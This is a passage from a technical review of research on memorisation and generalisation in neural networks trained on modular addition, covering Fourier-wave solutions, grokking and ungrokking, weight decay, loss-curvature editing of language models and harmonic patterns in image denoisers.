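The theorem also covers sums of more numbers. Li and colleagues tested sums of four numbers mod 47 with 2,944 neurons, training on half of the 4.9 million possible combinations. After training, each neuron had almost all its energy at one frequency, and the network used the frequencies about equally. The proof describes only the optimum and doesn't guarantee that training reaches it. It also uses a different measure of weight size from ordinary weight decay.

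| Theory | Main conditions | Result on the complete table |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | enough neurons, special measure of weight size | the network with the largest margin uses one frequency per neuron |
| Kunin and colleagues | squaring neurons, squared-error loss, very small initial weights | neurons turn towards single frequencies, the strongest in the input first |
| He and colleagues | squaring neurons, cross-entropy, small initial weights | phases align, and the best-aligned frequency dominates |
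| Wang and colleagues | smooth activation, cross-entropy, small initial weights | frequencies evolve separately and compete |

The start of training and the optimum therefore favour the same kind of neuron, but none of these theorems covers the whole training of an ordinary network. Squaring makes the proofs easier, but He and colleagues report that it often makes training unstable, because a few well-aligned neurons grow so fast that they dominate the output. With ReLU, they consistently got the expected waves.

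Wang and colleagues come closest to a theory of partial tables. They start from statistics they call probability signatures, which include the probability of each combination of second number and answer for a given first number. On the complete table, these are the cyclic shifts that the DFT diagonalises. The waves therefore follow from the data, whereas He and colleagues assume a Fourier decomposition from the start. For a partial or corrupted table, Wang and colleagues bound the variance of the resulting error by a multiple of (1 − ρ + ξ)/ρ. This bound applies only to a single moment in training, so errors could still accumulate.

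The method also makes a prediction for XOR, an operation that compares two numbers bit by bit and returns a 1 wherever the bits differ. For the numbers 0 to 63, the corresponding eigenvectors are lists of +1 and −1 called the Hadamard basis, so each growing neuron should concentrate on one of these lists. Wang and colleagues trained a network on XOR and found this pattern. This is good evidence that the task determines the shape of the waves, since the same kind of network produces cosines for addition.

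A more direct test is less conclusive. Wang and colleagues trained 50 neurons on addition mod 7, once with the exact updates and once with their simplified equations. About half the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and 93% of those had the same one in both versions. With only three possible frequencies, about a third would agree by chance.

### The weights during memorisation on partial data

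He et al. divide the training of their partial-table network (p = 23, ρ = 0.75, weight decay of 2) into three stages. They observed these stages in one set-up and did not prove them, since their theorems cover only the complete table.

| Stage | Steps | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Size of the weights | Spectra of the neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 2,200 | rises to about 70%, all from mirror images | grows quickly | one frequency emerges amid noise |
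| Fast generalisation | 2,200 to 10,000 | rises to about 95% | still grows | the other frequencies fade |
| Slow cleanup | after 10,000 | approaches 100% | shrinks slightly | almost pure single waves |

In heat maps of 20 of the 512 neurons, the pattern is still rough at step 2,200, with substantial energy outside each neuron's strongest frequency. The average misalignment between the input and output phases falls during memorisation.

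He and colleagues explain the intermediate pattern as a disturbed version of the lottery, in which the frequencies compete as they would on the complete table. The missing pairs prevent their contributions from separating exactly, so some energy remains at the losing frequencies. The network can use this mixture to fit its training pairs. Weight decay then removes the weaker waves, while the strongest one keeps growing because it still reduces the loss.

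The calculation for the first update supports this explanation and suggests that Swaroop's networks looked less periodic at the same stage because their competition started with much more noise. The two set-ups also differ in p, width and weight decay, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of ρ.

This was a mild case of grokking, because accuracy began to rise soon after memorisation. The weights in Nanda and colleagues' transformer (ρ = 0.3) were already shrinking during the long plateau, whereas those in He and colleagues' network kept growing until most of the generalisation was complete. The three stages may therefore not apply in the same form to networks that memorise a small part of the table.

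### A neuron that never becomes a wave

*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that a ReLU neuron can fail to learn the Fourier solution even when trained on the complete addition table. The paper addresses a question that grew out of a problem formulated by Lionel Levine. If a network has a single hidden neuron and no weight decay, and the neuron is active for at least one pair at the start, must its weights almost surely end up at a single frequency?

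In Memana's construction, the neuron is active only for the pair (0, 0). Its two input weights for 0 are both ε/2, and its other input weights are negative enough to keep it inactive for every other pair. Its output weight is −A for 0, the right answer for this pair, and zero for all other answers, so when the neuron is active, it lowers only the right answer's score.

Training can correct this by raising the output weight or by making the neuron less active, and it does both at once. Dividing one rate of change by the other gives a quantity that stays constant:

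g² − p s²/(2(p − 1)),

where s is the neuron's activity and g is the difference between its output weight for a wrong answer and for the right one. If this quantity is positive at the start, s reaches zero while g is still positive. The neuron is then inactive for all pairs, its gradient vanishes and its weights freeze.

Each of its three lists is a constant plus a spike at 0, so every frequency has the same share of the non-constant energy, 2/(p − 1), which is 50% for p = 5 and 2.1% for p = 97. The same failure occurs for all sufficiently similar starting weights, so the failure has a positive probability when the initial weights are Gaussian.

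That probability can be extremely small. A pair (a, b) is active when uₐ is greater than −v_b. The values uₐ and −v_b are 2p independent draws from the same distribution, so when they are sorted by size, the two groups can interleave in (2p choose p) equally likely ways. Exactly one pair is active in only one of these. The chance is therefore 1 in 252 for p = 5 but about 7 × 10⁻⁵⁸ for p = 97. (This calculation is not from the paper.) Neurons may also switch off from other starting points, but the main construction describes almost none of the neurons in a large modular-addition network.

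An appendix gives stronger versions. In one, the neuron stays active for a single pair and memorises its answer, while its weights grow without limit. The spectrum again approaches a perfectly flat one, so the neuron memorises without any Fourier structure. The loss converges to (1 − 1/p²) ln p, meaning the network answers one pair with certainty and guesses on all the others. Memana reports that the language model GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the appendix, which Memana then reviewed and edited.

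The counterexample refutes the claim that training on modular addition forces every initially active ReLU neuron towards one frequency. It doesn't contradict the theorems of He and colleagues, which concern squaring neurons that start with small weights. A single ReLU neuron can't learn the whole table, and in a larger network the other neurons would change its updates. The counterexample's proofs require an activation function that is exactly zero over a range of inputs, so they don't cover activations that are positive everywhere, such as softplus. They also don't cover Adam or training on random batches.

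### Continuous inputs and low frequencies first

Another well-known link between Fourier analysis and memorisation concerns inputs such as an angle or a position instead of one-hot numbers. Networks tend to fit slow variations in the target before fast ones, which is called spectral bias or the frequency principle.

The simplest explanation applies to very wide networks whose weights barely move during training. For such a network, a fixed function K(x, x′), called its kernel, describes how much a training step on input x′ changes the output at x. The list of errors on the training inputs, r, evolves as dr/dt = −ηKr, where η is the learning rate and K is the matrix of kernel values between training inputs. If the inputs are n evenly spaced points on a circle and the kernel depends only on the angle between two points, this matrix is circulant, and the error at frequency k shrinks as exp(−ηλₖt),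 where λₖ is the corresponding eigenvalue of K.

Smooth kernels have small eigenvalues at high frequencies. The kernel of a ReLU network typically has a corner where its two inputs are equal, and the Fourier coefficients of a function with such a corner fall roughly as 1/k², where k is the frequency. Frequency 10 then takes about 100 times as long to fit as frequency 1.

If we add random errors to the target values at 101 such points, the errors have on average the same energy at each of the 50 frequencies. If the true pattern uses only frequencies 1 to 5, 90% of the noise energy is at higher frequencies. If training stops early, the network can therefore fit the pattern and little of the noise. To memorise the noise, it also has to fit the high frequencies, so late in training it learns mainly high-frequency noise.

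"Frequency" here describes how the network's output changes as the input moves round the circle. In modular addition, it describes how a neuron's weights vary along the list of numbers, and one doesn't imply the other. A ReLU neuron that receives the coordinates cos x and sin x responds with a clipped wave of one cycle, but many such neurons together can produce an output with much higher frequencies. The order of the inputs comes from their positions on the circle, so it exists even if the labels are random.

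The kernel argument gives a very different result for one-hot inputs, because the average kernel of a randomly initialised network then depends only on how many numbers two pairs share in the same position. Let K₂ be its value for identical pairs, K₁ for pairs that share one number and K₀ for pairs that share none. On the complete table, a pattern that depends on only one of the numbers and averages to zero has the eigenvalue p(K₁ − K₀) + K₂ − 2K₁ + K₀. Any pattern that averages to zero in every row and column has the eigenvalue K₂ − 2K₁ + K₀. This includes every non-constant wave in a + b, whatever its frequency.

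A network with a fixed kernel of this kind has no preference for low frequencies or for the addition rule, and at first it even learns random labels faster than correct ones. With squaring neurons, Gaussian input weights and training of the output weights alone, the kernel values are in the ratio K₂ : K₁ : K₀ = 12 : 6 : 4. The squared-error loss then initially falls three times as fast on a completely random table as on the correct one, because random labels happen to contain some patterns that depend on one number alone and some uneven label counts, which the correct table lacks. For the waves to appear, the input weights have to move far enough to change the kernel, as the theories of neuron growth describe.

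Wang and colleagues observed a related effect in real networks. During the first 100 epochs, the loss fell faster on wrongly labelled pairs than on correctly labelled ones at almost every level of corruption. They explain this by counting pairs that share both a number and a label, since fitting one such pair helps fit the other. On a complete table, a wrongly labelled pair has about two such matches on average, while a correctly labelled pair has only about 2ξ. A correctly labelled pair can match only wrongly labelled ones, because correct answers never repeat within a row or column of the addition table.

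### Predictions for different training sets

The predictions of the symmetry argument depend on the kind of training data. The middle column gives results from the calculation for random input weights, using p = 97 and separate input weights, with ρ = 0.3 for the partial tables.

| Training data | Share of the first update with the form of the rule | Expected weights once the network fits its data |
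|---|---|---|
| Complete, correct table | 100% | single waves, apart from neurons that switch off or store single pairs |
| Partial table, correct labels | 13% | roughly matching phases, with waves that become clearer as ρ increases |
| Partial table, ξ = 0.3 | 5% | the same but weaker, with more energy at other frequencies |
| Partial table, completely random labels | 0% | flat average spectrum, phases matching only by chance |

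The rule can still matter despite the small percentages, because they refer to one neuron, and the noise differs between neurons while the push towards matching phases is common to all of them. Swaroop's rebuilt accuracy at first fit declined as ξ rose, as expected.

One could test the predictions for partial tables by training the same network at several values of ρ and measuring the IPR and phases when it first fits 99% of its labels. If the IPR at that point did not increase with ρ, the missing pairs would not be the main source of the noise. A network trained on random labels on a continuous circle should instead fit the low frequencies first.

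## How memorisation and the general rule compete

A network trained on addition can fit its training pairs by memorising them or by computing the sums with sine and cosine waves, and it can hold both solutions at once. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that training favours the solution that needs smaller weights. Memorising needs larger weights as the training set grows, while the general rule needs weights of the same size for any number of examples.

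### Where storage becomes more expensive than the rule

Varma and colleagues call any mechanism in the network that turns inputs into logits a circuit. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from weights with a small norm. Once a network classifies every training pair correctly, larger logits still lower the cross-entropy loss by raising the probability of the correct answers, but weight decay favours smaller weights, which reduce the logits. If the general rule is more efficient than memorisation, the total loss can therefore keep falling as the rule's circuit strengthens and the memorising circuit weakens, even though both give the right answers on the training pairs.

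The size of the training set affects whether memorisation or the rule needs less weight. If one pair is added to the set, a network that uses the rule already answers it correctly and its weights can stay as they are, but a memorising network almost certainly gets it wrong and needs extra weight to store it. Storing a handful of examples should take less weight than the rule, so there should be a critical training set size at which both need the same amount.

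Suppose that storing one example takes a squared norm of m² and that different examples use separate weights, so memorising D examples takes m²D. (This assumption is not from the paper.) The general rule takes r² for any D. The two squared norms are equal at the crossing point, D* = r²/m².

Varma and colleagues prove how the network should divide its logits between two such circuits. Let w_G and w_M be the sizes of the logits that the rule and the stored answers contribute on the training pairs. The training loss depends only on their sum. Multiplying all weights of a κ-layer ReLU network without biases by c multiplies its output by c^κ, so logits of size w require a norm proportional to w^(1/κ). The cheapest division for κ < 2 is then

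w_G / w_M = (D/D*)^(κ/(2 − κ)).

The exponent is 1.5 when κ = 1.2, the value used in the paper's simulation. The table shows the result for p = 113, assuming that the rule takes as many resources as storing 1,000 examples.

| Training pairs | ρ | Norm for storage, relative to the rule | Share of the training logits from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 1.0 | 50% |
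| 3,830 | 0.30 | 2.0 | 88% |
| 12,769 | 1.00 | 3.6 | 98% |

In the simulation, the memorising circuit gives a confident wrong answer on every unseen pair, so the network answers correctly only if the general rule supplies more than half of the logits. Accuracy therefore jumps when the rule's share crosses half, even though the share changes gradually. Changing the strength of weight decay scales the penalty on both circuits equally, so it should not move this crossing point.

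When κ is 2 or more, the theorem implies that only the more efficient circuit survives. A two-layer ReLU network already has κ = 2, so the model predicts no lasting mixtures of the two circuits in ordinary networks. Experiments did find some, so the model is more reliable for predicting that a crossing exists than for predicting what happens near it.

Efficiency also doesn't explain why memorisation comes first. Varma and colleagues built a slow start for the general rule into their simulation. When the rule was more efficient than memorisation but slower to learn, the test loss fell late, as in grokking. When the rule was less efficient, the test loss never fell, and when both circuits learned at the same speed, it fell without a delay. Varma and colleagues leave the cause of the slow start open. It may be that weak waves grow disproportionately slowly, as they do in the growth equations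 of Wang and colleagues.

### Losing the rule by training on less data

Varma and colleagues tested the account on one-layer transformers that add mod 113, by measuring how large the weights had to be to produce logits of a given size. For memorisation, they used networks trained on completely random labels. For the general rule, they used large, correctly labelled training sets and networks in which waves in a + b − c made up over 95% of the norm of the logits. The memorising networks needed larger weights when they had more examples to store, while the size of the training set made no difference to the weights needed by networks that used the rule. The size needed also varied widely with the random starting weights, and some memorising networks needed smaller weights than some that used the rule.

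Training on random labels measures memorisation cleanly, but it may overstate how hard correct answers are to memorise, because a network can use mirror-image pairs and shared labels before it has learned to add.

A more surprising prediction is that a network should lose the rule if it continues training on too few pairs. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full table until the networks added perfectly, then continued with only 390 to 1,494 of the pairs. Training accuracy stayed at 100%, but on the smallest sets, accuracy on the omitted pairs, which the networks had already learned, fell to nearly zero. The researchers call this "ungrokking". It happened even though nothing in the reduced data contradicted the rule. Accuracy dropped sharply at almost the same number of pairs for every strength of weight decay they tried. They saw similar drops on many other tasks in modular arithmetic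 and permutations.

Ungrokking strongly supports the account, because a difference in learning speed alone doesn't explain why a network loses a rule it has already learned. It also shows that a network can go from the Fourier solution back to stored answers even when its training data remain correct.

Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits should be about equally strong. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from random weights on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, and at least six clearly ended with intermediate accuracy on unseen pairs, including one at 83%. Another network, trained on 1,532 pairs, reached about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for 10 million more and then rose to 100%. The researchers suspect that the network had learned a more efficient version of the rule.

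The critical size also depends on the network's initial weights. Networks that started with the rule ended at around 70% accuracy when trained on 800 to 1,000 pairs, whereas a network that started with random weights needed about 2,000 pairs to reach the same accuracy. The starting point wouldn't matter if efficiency alone decided the outcome, so Varma and colleagues call the critical size "an oversimplified concept".

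They also split the logits into waves in a + b − c and a remainder, which they attribute to memorisation. They acknowledge that this split overstates the rule, because any memorised table of correct answers also contains some of these waves. For a pure lookup table, the right answer's score in the wave part is about ρ/(1 − ρ) times its score in the remainder. That ratio would rise about fourfold, from 0.03 to 0.13, as the number of pairs increased from 390 to 1,494. The measured ratio changed by six orders of magnitude, so the overstatement can't explain the trend.

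### The dispute over weight decay

In this account, weight decay favours efficient circuits, so without it the rule should have no advantage. Nanda and colleagues' networks needed weight decay or a similar method to grok, but Gromov's did not. Varma and colleagues call grokking without weight decay the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suggest that gradient descent also has a regularising effect, which adds to that of weight decay. They also cite Nanda and colleagues for the weaker claim that grokking without weight decay is slower and often much harder to obtain.

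In an online discussion with Kaarel Hänni, *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, Dmitry Vaintrob calls it a "persistent myth" that modular addition requires explicit regularisation. In his experiments with Nina Rimsky, efficiently designed networks often generalised at once without any, and some networks with frozen layers did better without regularisation than with it.

Much of the disagreement comes from using "grokking" in two senses. Hänni uses the word in its original sense of delayed generalisation, while Vaintrob uses it for any sudden rise in accuracy on unseen examples. In most of the networks Vaintrob and Rimsky studied, that rise came well before training accuracy passed 50%. Their results show that a network can learn the rule without weight decay, but most of them are not evidence about delayed generalisation.

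The size of the initial weights also matters, as a toy model shows. In *The Geometry of Grokking*, Muşat (2025) trains the model ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with a squared-error loss on a single example, 1 + 1 = 2. Every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fits this example perfectly, but only (1, 1) adds every pair of numbers correctly. Muşat starts the weights at (−1, 1) and uses weight decay. The other two rows follow from the same equations.

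| Starting weights | Weight decay | Weights once the example is fitted | Final weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | small | about (0, 2) | almost (1, 1) |
| (−1, 1) | none | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| (0, 0) | none | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The loss moves both weights by the same amount, so it can't change the difference between them. Only weight decay can shrink that difference, at a rate of 2λ, where λ is the decay strength. The error shrinks at a rate of about 4. With λ = 0.01, fitting is 200 times as fast as the later move to (1, 1), and halving λ doubles the delay. If the weights start at zero, there is no difference to remove, so the model generalises at once without weight decay. Vaintrob also says, drawing on *Omnigrok*, that small initial weights can replace explicit regularisation.

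The toy model cannot reproduce Gromov's result, in which generalisation came late and without weight decay. In the model, the weights stop changing when the loss reaches zero. A classifier can reach 100% training accuracy well before that, and the remaining loss can continue to change the weights. With cross-entropy, the loss never reaches zero.

Vaintrob also found that generalisation depended heavily on the optimiser and learning rate. Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, favoured generalisation more than ordinary stochastic gradient descent, and so did fairly large learning rates. Training for longer with smaller steps did not give the same result. His preferred explanation is that gradients from small batches are noisier around memorised solutions, where each example pulls the weights in its own direction, and that this noise pushes the network away from those solutions.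 However, Varma and colleagues used the whole training set for every update and their networks still grokked, so batch noise can't be necessary.

The claims are therefore compatible if we distinguish generalisation from delayed generalisation. Weight decay is one of several influences that lead a network to the general rule, and it matters most when the initial weights are large enough that the network first reaches a solution that doesn't generalise.

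### Shrinking the weights without losing the training answers

Muşat proves a more general version of what happens in the toy model. Near the set of weights that give zero training loss, the gradient of the loss is almost perpendicular to the set, so the loss keeps the network close to the set but barely moves it along the set. Weight decay moves the network along the set in the direction that reduces the norm of the weights fastest. The proof assumes a squared-error loss, a smooth network with enough weights to memorise all the data, continuous training and very weak weight decay. It doesn't cover cross-entropy, which most of the transformer experiments use.

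The theorem also doesn't imply that the smallest weights generalise. If the example 1 + 1 = 2 came from the rule "double the first number", the model would still end up with weights (1, 1) and get most other examples wrong.

For modular addition, Muşat derives what the norm rewards in a two-layer network. Let W₁ be the input weights, H the table of hidden activity with one row per training pair, and Y the table of right answers. If the output weights are always the smallest ones that reproduce the training answers exactly, the input weights move so as to reduce

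‖W₁‖² + Tr(Yᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹Y).

The second term is the squared norm of those output weights. Suppose n training pairs share an answer, and their hidden activity is orthogonal to that of all other pairs. If each pair's activity has length 1 and any two of the n have an inner product of k, together they contribute n/(1 + (n − 1)k) to the squared norm (this calculation is not from the paper). For 13 pairs, the contribution is 13 if their activity is unrelated, 1.9 if k = 0.5 and 1 if it is identical. Storing examples separately therefore increases the squared norm with every example, while a shared representation of the sum does not, as Varma and colleagues assumed. This example leaves out the input weights, which add their own penalty.

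Muşat simulated these dynamics for p = 37 with 512 ReLU neurons and ρ = 0.7, counting (a, b) and (b, a) as one pair, which leaves about 13 training pairs per answer. The simulated network fitted its training pairs exactly from the first step, but its accuracy on unseen pairs was no better than guessing for about 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000. Meanwhile, the input weights arranged the numbers on circles of equal size, in perpendicular planes and with mostly separate hidden neurons for each frequency. Shrinking the norm can therefore produce waves even when the training loss is already zero. Because the simulation imposes memorisation from the start, it does not show what weights a network has when it first fits its data through ordinary training.

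### Loss curvature as a way to separate them

Excluded loss and the IPR require researchers to know the order of the inputs and which waves to look for. Loss curvature requires neither, so researchers can also measure it in language models. It describes how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, gives the curvature in every direction. Each of its eigenvectors is a direction in weight space, and the corresponding eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction.

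Earlier studies found that the loss on a single memorised example is sharply curved, because a small change in the weights can destroy the stored answer. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, point out that when the loss is averaged over many examples, it curves less along directions specific to one memorised example than along directions that many examples share. If a network stores 1,000 examples, each with its own direction, along which the curvature is 50 for that example and zero for the rest, the average curvature along each of these directions is only 0.05. A direction that every example uses, with a curvature of 1 for each, has an average of 1. Removing the directions with low average curvature should therefore remove mostly stored examples.

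The Hessian of a language model is far too large to compute, since its size is the square of the number of weights. Merullo and colleagues, who work at the AI company Goodfire, use an approximation called K-FAC. For each weight matrix W, they record the activity a that enters it and the gradient g of the loss at its output, over about 20 million tokens (words or parts of words). The labels for this loss come from the model's own predictions. Two averages summarise the recordings:

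A = average of aaᵀ, G = average of ggᵀ.

Let vⱼ be the eigenvectors of A, with eigenvalues μⱼ, and uᵢ those of G, with eigenvalues λᵢ. Each pair gives one component uᵢvⱼᵀ of the weight matrix W, with coefficient uᵢᵀWvⱼ and estimated curvature λᵢμⱼ. The researchers rank the components by curvature, keep the highest until they account for a chosen share of the total, set the rest to zero and reassemble the matrix.

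For example, if the λs are 4 and 1 and the μs are 3 and 1, the four curvatures are 12, 4, 3 and 1. Keeping 60% of the total requires only the first component, and keeping 75% requires the first two.

Merullo and colleagues edited three layers of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion weights, keeping 60% of the curvature. They tested the edited model on passages and quotations that the original had reproduced almost perfectly. They compared the edit with BalancedSubnet, which learns from a list of passages to forget, and singular value decomposition (SVD), which removes the weakest components of a matrix without using the data. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

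| | Unedited | K-FAC | SVD | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Historical quotations recited exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 17.5% | 60.0% |
| Perplexity on other text | 19.0 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 23.6 |

The K-FAC edit doesn't require a list of passages to forget, although the researchers used memorised passages to choose which layers to edit. It also suppressed quotations that weren't used to choose the layers. But SVD did almost equally well on this model, so these figures alone don't show that curvature is essential. K-FAC's advantage was clearer on a model with 1 billion weights, where 27.7% of the quotations survived, compared with 39.6% with SVD.

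An experiment with images is closer to the modular-addition studies because it uses wrong labels. The researchers trained an image classifier with 10% of the training labels corrupted (ξ = 0.1). After the K-FAC edit, the share of wrong labels that it reproduced fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, and the share of those images that it labelled correctly rose from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. After the SVD edit, it labelled 58.9% of the mislabelled images correctly, and its accuracy on new images was 67.8%. Like the networks of Doshi and colleagues, the classifier had learned a usable general solution as well as the wrong labels, and removing part of the weights uncovered that solution.

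### Reasoning, facts and arithmetic after the edit

The edited language model kept very different shares of its original accuracy on different kinds of task.

| Task | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

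Accuracy on common factual relations, such as a country's largest city, changed little, but accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%. In mathematics, the edit seems to have harmed calculation most. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same correct reasoning as before but gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220. Accuracy on a set of harder mathematics questions fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while accuracy on computer science questions from the same benchmark stayed at about 26%.

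Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a summary for general readers, compares the arithmetic result to people's reliance on memorised multiplication tables. The result could also arise if the model adds by a general rule but rarely uses it, because average curvature depends on how many examples use a direction, not on whether the direction is arbitrary or regular. If only one token in a hundred involves addition, even a perfect Fourier adder would have a hundredth of the average curvature it would have in a network that only adds. The edit might then remove it along with the memorised text. Merullo and colleagues allow for this in their limitations, where they cite evidence from Kantamneni and Tegmark that language models add with trigonometry and say that low-curvature directions could contain "precise and sophisticated structure".

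The results suggest that language models store rare facts and passages in directions that few other examples use, as one would expect of an associative memory. They don't rule out a regular arrangement among the memorised passages, such as a polygon or the smooth waves of a graph. Testing this would require looking for such patterns in the removed components and comparing them with shuffled components.

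Modular addition would be a natural test of what the method removes, but in the first layer K-FAC can't distinguish a wave from any other pattern over the numbers. On the complete table with one-hot inputs, every non-constant direction of that layer's input has the same eigenvalue in A, 1/p. K-FAC could distinguish waves from other patterns only in later layers, where the incoming activity already has some structure.

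In small networks, one can use the exact Hessian instead. An early experiment on modular addition moved a trained network's weights away from their minimum along directions chosen using Hessian eigenvectors. All the circles in the first layer were intact at a distance of 10 units, but at 15 units only one had broken. The method thus isolated a single frequency, which is one part of the general rule, without a Fourier transform. It did not separate the rule from memorised examples.

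### Waves in image denoisers

Networks that remove noise from images also move from memorising to generalising as the training set grows, and those that generalise contain wave-like patterns. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues trained pairs of these networks on separate sets of face photographs, then used them to generate new images from the same random noise. With 1 to 100 training images, each network reproduced faces from its own set. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that resembled none of their training images.

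To see how a denoiser works, the researchers computed its Jacobian, the matrix that describes how each output pixel responds to each input pixel. Its eigenvectors are image patterns, and the denoiser keeps those with eigenvalues near 1 and removes those with eigenvalues near 0. In a network trained on 100,000 faces, the patterns were waves that followed the contours of the face and filled its smooth areas. Patterns with smaller eigenvalues had higher frequencies.

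The Jacobian of a pure memoriser should have different patterns. Kadkhodaie and colleagues show that the best possible denoiser has a Jacobian proportional to the covariance of the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. If only two training images are possible, this matrix has a single pattern, the difference between them. With N images, every pattern is a combination of such differences. Nothing except regularity in the images themselves would make these patterns waves. The paper's main analysis found wave patterns in networks trained on 100,000 images, so it doesn't test this prediction.

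Two further experiments suggest that the waves come partly from the architecture. One used images of a disk in which only five things varied, namely the disk's two coordinates, its size, its brightness and the brightness of the background. At low noise, an ideal denoiser needs five patterns for these images. The trained network used these five but also extra waves along the disk's edge and in the background, which made it worse at removing noise. In the other, the researchers rearranged the pixels of every face in the same way, and the denoiser performed substantially worse. Renaming the numbers in modular addition has no such effect, but the denoisers use convolutions, which process neighbouring pixels together, so spatial order is built in before training.

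In the later paper *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, the small denoiser stored copies of its training photographs, which fits the covariance argument. These copies can contain waves, but the waves come from the photographs rather than from memorising.
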